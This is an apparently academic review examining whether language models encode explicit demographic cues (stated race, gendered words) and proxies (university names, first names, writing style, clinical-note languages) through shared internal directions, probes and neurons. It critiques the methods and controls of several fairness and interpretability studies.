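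This is only a suspicion, and there is evidence against it. Sun and colleagues found that the values barely change from one text to another, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the activations containing them keep the same direction across inputs. Subtracting the activations for one sentence of a pair from those for the other should therefore cancel nearly all of the effect. The values also appear early and fade in the last layers, where the grids are most intense. But a small remainder from a very large value can still exceed an ordinary difference. In Llama-2-7B, the largest value averaged about 2,557 and varied by about 141 between texts, while a typical entry was 0.2. Drawing the same grid for an unrelated contrast, such as good and bad credit, would help settle the question. If group 16 stood out again, the hot spot would not be specific to race.

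### The score at the university's name

To study proxies, Cook and Kazinnik computed a concept score for every token in a sentence mentioning BYU and in the same sentence mentioning Howard. The score spikes at the university's name and stays close to zero elsewhere. They conclude that the model represents the university as an indicator of race.

The appendix repeats the plot for the other four models, and in all four, BYU and Howard score in opposite directions. The appendix also confirms that the race direction came from stated race, so the plots test whether university names fall along the same direction as explicit mentions of race.

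This is weak evidence for a shared direction. Any two universities will differ somewhat along any direction, even a random one. If landing on opposite sides were a coin toss in each model, it would happen in all four about one time in 16. Cook and Kazinnik report no scores for random directions, which would show how large a spike to expect from swapping names. They also don't say how much of the change from BYU to Howard lies along the race direction, or how that amount compares with the change from "white" to "Black". A colour scale fitted to the data could make a twentieth of the stated-race effect look the same as nine tenths of it.

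The plot also doesn't show which layers respond. Judging by its caption, each sentence is a single row with one score per token, pooled across layers. A spike could come from layer 2, where activations still mostly reflect the word itself, or from layer 28.

The near-zero scores elsewhere deserve more attention than the spike at the university's name, because any method would find a difference at the word the researchers changed. Activations at later tokens can also differ between the two sentences, and the model produces the interest rate from the last token. If the model had inferred the applicant's race and was using it to set the rate, one might expect a clearly nonzero score there. A low score doesn't rule out an effect, though, since the information could reach the answer along another direction or through attention back to the name in a later layer.

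### Howard and BYU differ in more than race

The choice of universities makes the spike harder to interpret, although Howard and BYU do differ sharply by race. According to Data USA's *Howard University* page, 67.5% of Howard's students in 2024 were Black, while BYU (2025) reports that 0.5% of its students are Black.

BYU also belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and is in Provo, Utah, which is far from Washington, D.C., both culturally and geographically. A direction built from "Black" and "white" could pick up some of these differences if the model associates religion or region with race.

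Student debt complicates the comparison more, because lenders have a legitimate interest in it. NCES's *College Navigator*, a US government database, lists BYU's tuition and fees at $6,688 for 2024–25 and shows that only 11% of its undergraduates had federal student loans the year before. CollegeData's *Howard University* page lists tuition and fees of $33,344 and average debt of $29,646 among 2024 graduates. A model with no information about race could still give the Howard graduate a higher rate on the short prompt, which gives only a credit score. The expanded prompt states the applicant's debt payments as a share of income, so the university name should have less effect. The gap did shrink, from 27 basis points to 1 in Mistral and from 42 to 4 in Llama 8B, but it would also shrink if the models had been using race to guess at missing finances.

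Real lenders have used universities in this way. Protect Borrowers' *New report finds educational redlining penalizes borrowers who attended community colleges* describes a test of the online lender Upstart in which a hypothetical Howard graduate would have paid $3,499 more over a five-year loan than a similar New York University graduate.

The "race effect" an experimenter measures in the same models can also depend on which historically Black university they pick. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, asked four versions of ChatGPT what salary a new graduate should request, and varied the university across about 50 options. Among the historically Black universities, Howard raised the figure by an average of $185 compared with naming no university, while Spelman lowered it by $761, Florida A&M by $1,286 and Dillard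 by $1,997. Hogwarts, a fictional school, raised it by $1,397.

The obvious remedy is to test many universities of each kind and also compare those within each kind, such as Howard with Morehouse. If two universities of the same kind scored as far apart on the race direction as Howard and BYU, the spike would reflect universities in general. Cook and Kazinnik report scores for no other universities. A later mortgage study, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), used names instead of universities, with 15 for each race, so its results depend less on any one name.

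### Closing the gap with a control vector

An intervention could show whether stated and implied race have the same effect inside the model, even if the plots can't. Cook and Kazinnik suspect that instructions to be unbiased only mask the problem, so they added multiples of a race direction to the models' activations and checked whether the interest-rate gap closed. The evidence on instructions is mixed. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that simple changes to a mortgage prompt reduced gaps from both stated and implied race, but Agarwal and colleagues found that anti-bias instructions sometimes widened them.

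The correction changes only one group's applications. Cook and Kazinnik measure the gap that remains as:

L(α, a, b) = |G(X_a) − G′(X_b | α)|

Here G(X_a) is the ordinary output for group a, and G′(X_b | α) is the output for group b after adding the control vector at strength α. The strength was chosen by testing values from −0.2 to 0.2 in steps of 0.02, first on the white applications and then on the Black ones, and keeping the combination of group and strength that left the smallest gap. The table shows the average gap, ignoring its sign, before and after adding the vector, with the chosen α in brackets.

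| Model | Short prompt, stated | Short prompt, implied | Expanded prompt, stated | Expanded prompt, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.9 → 37.6 (0.16) | 42.1 → 26.4 (0.08) | 6.5 → 6.1 (−0.04) | 3.6 → 3.2 (0.02) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.7 → 5.2 (−0.04) | 6.1 → 3.6 (0.02) | 32.4 → 9.5 (−0.04) | 16.2 → 7.0 (0.04) |
| Mistral v0.3 | 29.2 → 16.8 (−0.04) | 29.3 → 16.1 (0.04) | 14.0 → 3.9 (0.06) | 1.3 → 1.3 (0) |
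| Command R | 110.5 → 100.4 (0.2) | 20.1 → 15.2 (−0.2) | 23.5 → 12.8 (−0.2) | 22.1 → 17.4 (0.2) |
| Command R+ | 27.8 → 21.3 (0.2) | 27.1 → 21.6 (−0.1) | 17.6 → 12.0 (−0.16) | 12.2 → 9.8 (−0.14) |

Cook and Kazinnik report that the gap fell by about 33% on average and by roughly 70% at best. On short prompts, it fell by about 34% for both stated race and university names. On expanded applications, it fell by 45% for stated race but only 22% for university names, partly because Mistral had almost no university gap to reduce.

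These reductions are probably overestimates. Cook and Kazinnik chose the best strength separately for each model, prompt and cue, then measured the reduction on the same 197 applicants they had used to choose it. Since zero was one of the available strengths, the chosen strength could never widen the gap. Even a random vector would sometimes have appeared to reduce the gap under this procedure, and they didn't test one. For Command R, the chosen strength was at the edge of the permitted range all four times, so the best strength may lie outside that range.

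A smaller average gap didn't always mean fewer unequal offers. When the short prompt to Mistral included universities, the correction cut the average gap by almost half but increased the number of applicants with unequal rates from 58 to 72. In one example, the correction closed the gap by raising Mistral's rates for white applicants to match those for Black applicants, without lowering anyone's rate.

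Whether the mortgage result is evidence of a shared representation depends on where the control vector came from. If Cook and Kazinnik derived it from sentences saying "Black" and "white", then closing the gap between Howard and BYU would be the best evidence in the paper that explicit race labels and university names act through the same part of the activation. In the appendix, they confirm this source for the concept scores, but they don't state it for the vector they used to correct the university prompts. If they built that vector from pairs of universities, its success shows only that a university direction can offset a university's effect.

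The sign of α flips between stated and implied race in seven of the nine cases where both are non-zero, but this is compatible with a shared representation and doesn't establish that the two cues need opposite corrections. In Cook and Kazinnik's notation, a positive α means that the search changed the Black applicants' activations, and a negative α means that it changed the white applicants'. In Mistral's short prompt, α is −0.04 for stated race and 0.04 for the universities. These opposite signs can occur with a single direction because pushing white applicants one way and Black applicants the other can close a gap along it.

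The result is also compatible with the opposite interpretation. Cook and Kazinnik caution that the link between the sign and the group varies across models, tasks and prompts, and in their loan-approval example a positive α changes the decisions for white applicants. If they extracted a new vector for the university prompts, its sign could also have flipped, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. A cleaner experiment would be to choose a vector and a strength using applications that state race, then apply both unchanged to the same group in new applications that mention only a university.

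## Classifiers trained on hidden states

Researchers can run this kind of transfer test without steering the model by using a classifier. They train it to recognise race from the model's activations on applications that state it, then check whether it also recognises race in applications that only mention a university. A simple classifier like this is called a probe. Researchers have built many probes for sensitive attributes, but usually for one kind of cue at a time, so they know much more about which layers represent gender or nationality than about whether different cues activate the same representation.

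### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Logistic regression, the usual version, converts this total into a probability:

P(group A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

The probe assigns an activation h to group A when w · h + b is above zero, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The weights form a direction in activation space, so w · h is a concept score and b sets the cut-off.

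Training looks for the direction that best separates the groups, which may not be the one that difference in means gives. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, give the best direction for the case where both groups' activations have the same bell-shaped spread:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ

Δ is the difference between the groups' means, and Σ records how activations vary within a group. Suppose Δ is (2, 2), and within each group the first number has a variance of 4 and the second has a variance of 1. Difference in means weights the two numbers equally. The best probe has weights proportional to (0.5, 2), so it relies mostly on the second number, which varies less within each group.

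Probes can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the attribute. When an activation has more dimensions than there are training examples, a linear probe can almost always classify those examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy is therefore informative only on new examples, and even then the probe may have learned to detect something other than the attribute.

### Controls in a study of nationality

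Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, used four controls that address these problems. They had Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, write introductions to research articles as a British or Chinese academic. They combined each of 45 prompts with six personas, which also varied the academic's role and language of instruction, to produce 270 texts, half for each nationality. At each of 35 layers, they averaged the activations over each text's generated tokens and trained a probe to predict nationality from these averages. The table shows results for layer 18, where the probe did best.

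| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe, cross-validated on 216 texts | 96.8% |
| Probe, 54 texts kept aside | 100% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 49.9% |
| Text-only classifier, cross-validated | 37.1% |
| Text-only classifier, 54 texts kept aside | 46.3% |
| Probe trained on one family of prompts and tested on another | 58.9% to 93.3% |

Shuffling the labels shows how well the same probe does when there is nothing to learn. Jackson and colleagues define selectivity as the real accuracy minus the shuffled accuracy, which is 0.469 here. Selectivity matters most when the groups differ in size. Their probe for role (postdoc or student) reached 94.0% accuracy, and their probe for language of instruction reached 88.4%. But two thirds of the personas were postdocs, and shuffled labels gave 57.5% for role and 50.4% for language. The role probe therefore had lower selectivity than the language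 probe, at 0.365 compared with 0.380.

Shuffling the labels can't reveal a confound, because it breaks the link between the labels and everything else in the text. The text-only classifier, which uses only the words and word pairs in the generated text, checks for one. If it had performed as well as the probe, the activations might have contained no information about the labels beyond what the vocabulary provides.

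However, the text-only classifier's 37.1% accuracy is suspiciously low, since the two groups are equal in size and reversing its answers would make it right 62.9% of the time. One likely cause is that each prompt produced both British and Chinese texts on the same subject. If most of a prompt's British texts are in the training set, the classifier may learn to associate their subject with "British" and then misclassify the Chinese ones in the test set. Jackson and colleagues describe balancing the labels across the split, but not keeping each prompt's texts in the same set. The baseline therefore probably understates how well the words alone predict the label.

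The last control tests whether the probe works on prompts of a different form. Two families of prompts asked for introductions of about 200 words on academic English and teaching in engineering, and the third asked for longer ones on ethics and social theory. Five of the six combinations of training and test families scored above 84.4%. The sixth, a probe trained on one of the first two families and tested on the third, scored 58.9%, so its direction was partly specific to the subject.

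None of the four controls rules out the possibility that the probe detected a lasting trace of the word "Chinese". The prompt stated the nationality, and every generated token could draw on the prompt through attention, but the text-only classifier had no access to it. This would also explain why Jackson and colleagues found no significant differences in grammar or hedging across the full texts, even though the probe separated them so well. A stricter test would be to run the finished texts through the model again without the persona. If the probe still worked, the writing itself would be acting as a proxy for nationality.

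### Writing style and sign-off names

*It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) compared writing style and a name as cues to a user's gender. Both are proxy cues because a name only implies gender, although the paper calls the name an explicit cue.

GPT-4 rewrote each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two ways. The requests came from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. One version used features that linguists associate with women's writing: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", "we" in place of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other avoided them. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites asked for the same task as the original.

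Across four models, responses to the women-associated requests tended to be easier to read and use shorter words, and they were less formal in all three kinds of document. The effects on complexity were strongest in emails and job applications, while the 27 resignation letters were too few to show much. Word counts differed significantly only in GPT-4's emails, although the abstract describes the responses as shorter. The responses didn't differ in politeness, even though the women-associated requests contained at least seven times as many politeness markers.

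Van Koevering and Field argue that the models were doing more than copying the style of the request. In GPT-4, the complexity of the prompt explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the response. But much of the remaining variation could come from differences between tasks. A more informative test would be whether the gap between the two versions disappears once their complexity is equal.

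Next, they added "Sign off as" and a common male or female name to each prompt. The name had no significant effect on the complexity or style of the responses, while the effects of writing style were about as large as before.

Probes trained on Llama-3.2-3B's activations, averaged over tokens, identified writing style with 96.2% accuracy at layer 1 of 28. Accuracy peaked at 98.8% at layer 5 and stayed above 96% through the last layer. Accuracy for the gender of the name also peaked at layer 5, but at only 71.7%, and was between 61% and 68% in most later layers.

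Van Koevering and Field suggest that the name occupies a smaller part of the activation and contributes less to the output. A simpler explanation for the lower accuracy on the name is that averaging dilutes it more than hedges and "we", because the name appears once and they can appear throughout. The style probe also lacks a text-only baseline. Van Koevering and Field confirmed with a word search that the two versions differed in these features, so a classifier that counted words might do nearly as well. An early peak in accuracy is consistent with the probe detecting individual words, since Hai and Li found that the best layer for detecting demographic words in GPT-2 Small and BERT was often the first or second, and never the last.

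Van Koevering and Field conclude that style and name gender lie in "largely orthogonal subspaces" of layer 5. Their evidence is the shared peak and the style probe's nearly equal performance with women's names (97.8%) and men's names (97.6%). They report neither the angle between the two probes' directions nor a test of one probe on the other cue.

The style probe would work equally well with both sets of names even if the two cues shared a single direction. Suppose a women-associated style adds 3 to a score and a woman's name adds 1 to it. The gap between the styles is then 3 for both sets of names. Across all the prompts, the scores are 0, 1, 3 and 4, with men's and women's names alternating, so no single cut-off can classify more than 75% of the names correctly. The observed 71.7% accuracy is compatible with a single shared direction, but also with a weak name signal in a separate direction.

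The abstract places names and style in the same representational space, "suggesting shared underlying mechanisms". The data support only the claim that they share layers, and only weakly, because the classifier's accuracy on style barely changes between layers 1 and 28. The claim that they share a direction is untested. The behavioural results count against a shared effect, since style changed the responses and names did not.

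Van Koevering and Field also copied activations from the men-associated version of each prompt into the run on the women-associated version, one layer at a time. Swapping at layers 0 to 7 changed the next-word probabilities most, but the change at layer 22 was still more than four fifths as large. Each swap transfers everything that differs between the two versions, so the results show that the rewording matters but not that gender does. Oddly, the probes were at chance at layer 0, where swapping had one of the largest effects and averaged word embeddings should already reveal whether a prompt contains "maybe". Steering with the style probe's direction made the text more hedged, but it stayed coherent only within a narrow range of strengths.

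### Training on one cue and testing on another

Testing whether explicit cues and proxies share a direction in the hidden states takes two experiments. The first trains a probe on explicit cues, such as "Race: Black", and tests it on proxies, such as names. The second trains a probe on names and tests it on stated race. Both are necessary because a probe trained on one type of cue can work on the other even when the reverse fails.

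Suppose stating the race shifts an activation from (0, 0) to (3, 0), while a name shifts it to (1, 2). A probe trained on stated race by difference in means has weights (3, 0). The stated race scores 9, which puts the cut-off halfway to zero at 4.5. The name scores only 3, so the probe misses it. A probe trained on names has weights (1, 2) and a cut-off of 2.5. The stated race scores 3 on this probe, so the probe detects it. A researcher who ran only the first test might conclude that the cues have nothing in common. Measuring AUROC instead of accuracy reduces this problem because AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off.

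In an early project on user attributes, Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner (2024), a chatbot dashboard that used probes to estimate a user's demographics and to steer the model towards a different group. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Prompts* that TalkTuner's training conversations came from a model told to imitate users with given attributes, and revealed those attributes mostly through stereotypes. A probe trained on such conversations can't separate the effect of stereotypes from that of stated identity.

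Neplenbroek and colleagues separated them in the first of the two experiments. They trained probes on short introductions that either stated an attribute, such as "Hi, I'm an Asian man", or gave no information. The probes reached 100% accuracy by the middle layers. They then tested the probes on conversations in which the user never stated an attribute but asked six questions about stereotypical foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. In one, the user often eats miso soup. The table shows how many percentage points more often the probe predicted the stereotyped group after these conversations than after neutral ones.

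| Stereotyped group | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 91.4 | 24.6 | 0 |
| Black | 58.9 | 13.2 | 0 |
| Hispanic | 89.0 | 53.8 | 5.4 |
| White | 18.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Female | 57.0 | 19.9 | 0 |
| Male | 11.3 | 10.6 | 9.0 |

The comparison with neutral conversations matters because Gemma's probe drifted. By the end of a neutral conversation, it predicted "male" 61% of the time and "female" 36%, when the right answer was "no information". Even allowing for this drift, transfer was strong in Gemma, partial in Llama and almost absent in OLMo. OLMo's probe was still working, since it recognised a stated race 74.5% of the time at the end of a neutral conversation.

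In Gemma, stereotypes could also outweigh a stated identity. When users introduced themselves as white and then mentioned stereotypically Asian interests, the probe predicted "Asian" 68% of the time and "white" 32%. This is good evidence that stated identity and stereotypical interests affect some of the same directions.

There is less evidence that they affect the output in the same way. Adding the probe's weights for the user's stated group largely restored that group in the model's predictions. But when the user hadn't stated a group, steering towards "no information" generally failed, and the model mentioned the stereotyped group more often when answering indirect questions, such as a request for a story about the user.

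The test provides only limited evidence about loan applications because Neplenbroek and colleagues added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the race of this user is", before taking each activation. Like Cyberey and colleagues' question about dialect, this addition may have helped the two cues align, and a lender's prompt wouldn't include it.

The other limitation is that miso soup is related to the word "Asian" whether or not the model has inferred anything about the user. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) measured how far cultural references, hobbies and other cues moved activations. Larger shifts often came with larger changes in film recommendations, with a correlation of up to 0.87. They acknowledge a similar limitation, which is that their design can't separate a representation of the user's demographics from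 the subject matter of the cues.

Neplenbroek and colleagues didn't run the reverse experiment. *Tracing the Latent Threads* trained one set of probes on stated race and another on cues such as country in clinical notes, but compared the words associated with each set.

### From gendered words to first names

First names avoid much of the problem with subject matter, because a name such as "Jody" isn't a topic. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) extracted a gender direction from nine word pairs, such as "she" and "he", leaving out first names. They averaged each word's activations over 6,000 Wikipedia contexts and took the first principal component of the differences within pairs.

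They then placed 470 first names in a fixed set of sentences and trained two kinds of classifier to predict the gender usually associated with each name. One kind used the full activation, and the other used only the activation's score on the gender direction. The table shows the accuracy of the logistic regressions, along with scores on a random direction.

| Model | Full activation | Gender direction | Random direction |
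|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 55.6% |

A direction derived from explicit words therefore carries a good deal of information about names. This isn't a pure test of transfer, because the classifier learned its cut-off from names, but it could not learn a new direction.

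The table doesn't show that the direction contains everything the model represents about a name's gender. The classifier on the full activation had only 329 names for training and probably overfitted, which would explain how a single number could beat it. In Llama, scores on the direction correlated at 0.65 with a measure of how female each name is in US records. The model's responses correlated at 0.87 with that measure when An and colleagues asked it directly whether the named person was male or female. For Mistral, the figures were 0.40 and 0.91.

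The scores also depended on context. After "Jody is a nurse", the name's activation moved in the female direction, while a male-dominated job such as comedian moved it in the male direction. The effect was strongest for ambiguous names.

An and colleagues then asked whether these scores could reveal bias in a task. They took 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations, removed names and pronouns, inserted each of the 470 names and asked the model for the person's occupation. For each occupation, they calculated two correlations. The bias coefficient measures whether the model is more accurate for more feminine names. The internal coefficient measures whether names that score as more feminine make the correct occupation more probable. If the internal scores were a reliable guide to bias, the two would match. These are some of the results for Llama:

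| Occupation | Bias coefficient | Internal coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Nurse | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Professor | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Surgeon | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| Pastor | −0.55 | −0.65 |

Across all 28 occupations, the two coefficients correlated at 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. But the internal measure missed a strong bias for nurses, indicated one for professors, where accuracy hardly varied, and had the wrong sign for surgeons. An and colleagues concluded that the measure was too inconsistent to use for detecting bias.

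Some of the mismatch may come from comparing different outputs. The bias coefficient uses the model's top answer, while the internal coefficient uses the probability of the correct answer, which can change without altering the top answer. Even so, someone auditing the model on professors with the gender direction alone would have reported a bias that barely affected the model's accuracy.

### When a probe finds nothing

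A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the fault may lie in the test data. Hai and Li analyse what happens when only some texts contain a cue to the attribute. They call this share the purity, α, and assume that the remaining texts carry no information about the group. Their main theorem gives the highest AUROC that any probe can reach:

AUROC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

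Here s is the distance between the two groups' activations relative to the spread within each group, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The formula assumes that each group's activations follow a bell curve, that both groups have equal spread, and that texts without cues fall midway between them.

The three terms correspond to the possible outcomes of drawing one text from each group. With probability α², both texts contain a cue, and the probe compares groups a distance s apart. With probability 2α(1 − α), only one text contains a cue, and the distance is s/2. Otherwise, neither does, and the probe performs at chance. If 30% of texts in each group contain an unmistakable cue, 49% of pairs have no cue. The probe ranks half of those pairs incorrectly, so its AUROC can be at most 0.755.

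Hai and Li tested the formula on six models and four attributes: gender, race, religion and age. Their cues were explicit words, such as "White person" and "Black person". When every sentence contained a cue, the AUROC was 1.000 in all 24 cases. When 30% did, it was between 0.67 and 0.73, somewhat below the limit because a probe trained on 300 examples is imperfect. After measuring s once on the sentences with cues, they predicted the AUROC at nine levels of purity without further fitting. The average error was 0.015 in the median case and 0.048 in the worst.

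Proxies should be harder to detect because they usually separate the groups less. When s is 1, the formula allows an AUROC of 0.76 if every text contains the proxy, but only 0.58 if 30% do. An auditor with a small sample could easily mistake 0.58 for chance.

Another theorem gives the lowest purity that an audit can reliably detect. It is inversely proportional to s and to the square root of the number of test examples, so detecting a cue that is half as common takes four times as many examples. Even with unmistakable cues, an audit of 300 texts is reliable only if at least 5% to 6% of them contain one. Hai and Li argue that below that level, the auditor should report that the test was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased.

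The signal can be weak in real conversations, as opposed to constructed prompts. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, trained probes on two collections of conversations whose participants had reported their own demographics. They kept each participant's conversations in the same data split, so a probe couldn't score well by recognising someone from training. On the larger collection, with 26,521 conversations, probes on Gemma 3 12B beat the baselines in later layers for most attributes, but their F1 scores, averaged over groups, were generally below 0.3.

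The sample included so many conversations that its size is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores. Many conversations may contain no useful cues, or only weak ones. Either way, the near-perfect accuracy of probes on invented prompts is a poor guide to how much a model can infer from an ordinary user's messages. The same study found that conversation topics predicted the models' advice much better than demographics did. So in real conversations, even a probe that beats its baselines may be detecting what people in a group tend to discuss.

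## Individual neurons and sparse features

A probe can detect information about race in an activation without identifying which parts of the model put it there. Researchers look for those parts among neurons, the units inside each layer that add to the residual stream. If a stated race and a proxy worked through the same neurons, that would be more specific evidence of a shared representation than detecting both at the same layer.

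### How a neuron writes to the residual stream

Besides attention, each layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP contains thousands of neurons, and its output is the sum of their contributions:

MLP(x) = a₁(x)v₁ + a₂(x)v₂ + a₃(x)v₃ + …

Here x is the MLP's input, aⱼ(x) is a number measuring how strongly neuron j responds to it, and vⱼ is a vector that is the same for every input. For example, a neuron with the vector (2, 0, 1) adds (6, 0, 3) to the residual stream when its response is 3, and (−2, 0, −1) when its response is −1.

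The logit lens shows which words such a vector promotes. After the last layer, a model scores every word in its vocabulary by multiplying the activation, entry by entry, with that word's list of numbers and adding the products. The logit lens does the same calculation with the neuron's vector in place of the activation. If the lists are (1, 0, 1) for "Asian", (0, 1, 0) for "Russian" and (−1, 0, 0) for "bread", the vector (2, 0, 1) gives them scores of 3, 0 and −2, so the neuron promotes "Asian" when its response is positive.

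To find neurons related to an attribute, a researcher can rank them by the cosine between each neuron's vector and the direction of a probe for that attribute. For example, if a neuron's vector is (2, 0, 1) and the probe's direction is (1, 0, 1), the cosine is about 0.95.

Neither technique shows what makes a neuron respond. A neuron that promotes "Asian" could respond to text unrelated to Asian people. The logit lens also does not account for what later layers do to the vector, so it is more reliable near the end of the model.

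### Stated race and proxies in clinical notes

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao used these techniques to compare explicit cues with proxies in hospital notes. Some notes state the patient's race, as in "Pt is 42 yo AA female", where AA means African American. Others give only a language or country, for example by recording that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter.

Two probes were trained for each of three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B), one on the explicit cues and the other on the proxies. Both used the last layer's activations to classify patients as White, Black or Asian. Accuracy was 90% to 94% for explicit cues and 76% to 82% for proxies. The difference mostly disappeared when every group counted equally, with F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.85 for explicit cues and 0.74 to 0.80 for proxies.

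Under the logit lens, explicit probes for Black and Asian patients projected to group labels such as "African", "black" and "Asian", while proxy probes projected mostly to places, such as "Haiti" and "Cambodia". The proxy probe for White patients projected to "Russia" or "Moscow" in all three models because Russian was the most common language among the White patients, so its direction may represent speaking Russian more than being White.

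Llama's explicit probe for White patients projected to "bread", "Josh" and "Jackets", though the probe as a whole was 94% accurate, so a direction can evidently work well without projecting to sensible words.

Hu and colleagues then searched the last four layers for neurons whose vectors pointed in a similar direction to each probe's. They took the 20 with the highest cosine similarities and kept those whose words clearly fitted the group. The table shows which neurons they found with both probes.

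| Model | Group | Neurons on both lists | Words they promote | Share of proxy list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Black | 7195, 6824, 13826 | Jamaica, tropical, African | 3 of 3 |
| Llama | Asian | 5691 | Chinese, Beijing | 1 of 3 |
| Llama | White | none | | 0 of 4 |
| Mistral | Black | 8715 | African, Kenya | 1 of 1 |
| Mistral | White | none | | 0 of 4 |
| Qwen | Black | 10230, 10739 | slavery, Ghana | 2 of 2 |
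| Qwen | Asian | 13406, 6943, 15029 | Japanese, Asia, China | 3 of 7 |

Qwen's lists for White patients also share neuron 17660, which promotes "German" and "euro".

This is far more overlap than chance would produce. Llama's last four layers contain 57,344 neurons, so two random lists of 20 would have less than a 1% chance of sharing any. But random lists are a weak comparison, because neurons that promote any nationality might align with both probes. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), a study of medical image models, used a stricter control. It counted the features that were among the best predictors of both a disease and a patient's age or sex, then compared that count with the counts from 1,000 random shuffles of the demographic labels. Hu and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

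The pattern of overlap also suggests that the shared neurons may represent geography rather than race. "African American" and "Asian" both contain the name of a continent, so an explicit label and a proxy such as "Nigeria" or "Vietnam" could activate the same geographical neurons. "White" doesn't name a place, and for White patients the explicit and proxy lists share no neurons in either Llama or Mistral. Llama's only explicit neuron for White patients promotes "white" in several languages, while its proxy neurons promote words such as "Russian" and "Czech".

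Some neurons on the lists are only loosely connected to race. One of Qwen's "Asian" neurons promotes "habit", presumably because the Chinese character for it is also Xi Jinping's surname. One of its "Black" neurons promotes "Kenya" and "South Africa" along with "ctx", a programming abbreviation for "context".

### Changing the neurons

To test whether these neurons affect the output, Hu and colleagues gave the models notes that contained only proxies and asked them to choose the patient's race from three options. Llama classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen made the same mistake 27 times. Mistral's most common mistake was classifying White patients as Black, which it did 16 times.

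For these mistakes, they multiplied the positive responses of the neurons associated with the wrong answer by −5 and the negative ones by 5, so that every neuron strongly suppressed the words it normally promotes. Changing the explicit neurons corrected all of Qwen's mistakes, 75% of Mistral's and about 80% of Llama's. Changing the proxy neurons corrected fewer in every model. Stronger changes did more damage. With a factor of 20, 63% of Qwen's answers were no longer one of the options.

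So neurons found through stated race controlled the models' answers about patients whose race the notes only implied. This resembles the same-effect claim, but it is much easier to achieve on this task, because the models had to name a race and the neurons were in the last four layers, where they influence the next word fairly directly. Suppressing the word "Asian" there can stop a model from answering "Asian" however it reached that answer. It would presumably also make some correct answers about Asian patients wrong, but the correction rates don't count these errors because they cover only the models' original mistakes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the same neurons affect diagnosis or treatment.

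The comparison between explicit and proxy neurons was also uneven in the two models that made few mistakes. Mistral had five explicit neurons for Black patients and only one proxy neuron, which was also one of the five. Qwen had seven of each for Asian patients, but on the misclassified notes the explicit neurons' responses averaged 5.85, compared with −0.96 for the proxy neurons. Going by these averages, the intervention changed the explicit neurons' responses about nine times as much. The comparison is fairest in Llama, which had three neurons on each list, changes of similar size and 395 mistakes. The explicit neurons had more effect there too.

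Qwen's responses also show that the words associated with a neuron are a poor guide to what activates it. The model's explicit "Asian" neurons averaged 6.04 for White patients it correctly classified as White, but only 3.86 for Asian patients it correctly classified as Asian.

### Finding neurons by their response

Another way to find neurons is to measure which ones respond differently to the two sentences in a matched pair. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, did this with sentences such as "A [man/woman] approached the officer on the street." To calculate what they call a neuron's BiasScore, they averaged its response over the tokens in each sentence, took the absolute difference between the two averages, and averaged these differences over all the pairs for a category, such as religion or race.

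In three models of up to 3 billion parameters, the final layer had the highest average BiasScore in all 30 combinations of model, language and category. However, like a raw concept score, the BiasScore isn't adjusted for layers that respond more strongly to everything.

Martra and colleagues then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero and gave the models a standard test of stereotyping. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing 20 neurons for religion cut the stereotyping score on ambiguous questions from 6.00% to 1.50%. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing five cut it from 5.33% to 3.67%, but removing 40 raised it to 6.67%. Removing only the top neuron made little difference. Martra and colleagues attribute the reversals to the absolute value in the formula, which ranks neurons that strengthen a stereotype alongside neurons that weaken it. They didn't remove random neurons for comparison, so it is unclear how much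 of the change in scores is specific to the neurons they chose.

D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, also found that removing single neurons barely changed how likely GPT-2 was to produce stereotypes. D'Souza ranked neurons by the ratio of their responses to stereotyped words and to other words. This ratio becomes very large when the denominator is close to zero, so the ranking may have favoured neurons that hardly responded to anything.

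Martra and colleagues also checked whether different categories have different neurons. They took the top 1% of neurons for each category and measured the overlap between two lists as the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear on at least one list. In the Llama models, this gave 0.20 to 0.32, which means that any two categories share between a third and a half of their top neurons. For example, two lists of 100 that share 46 neurons contain 154 different neurons, which gives an overlap of 0.30. Martra and colleagues instead conclude from these figures that 66% to 88% of each category's neurons are unique to it.

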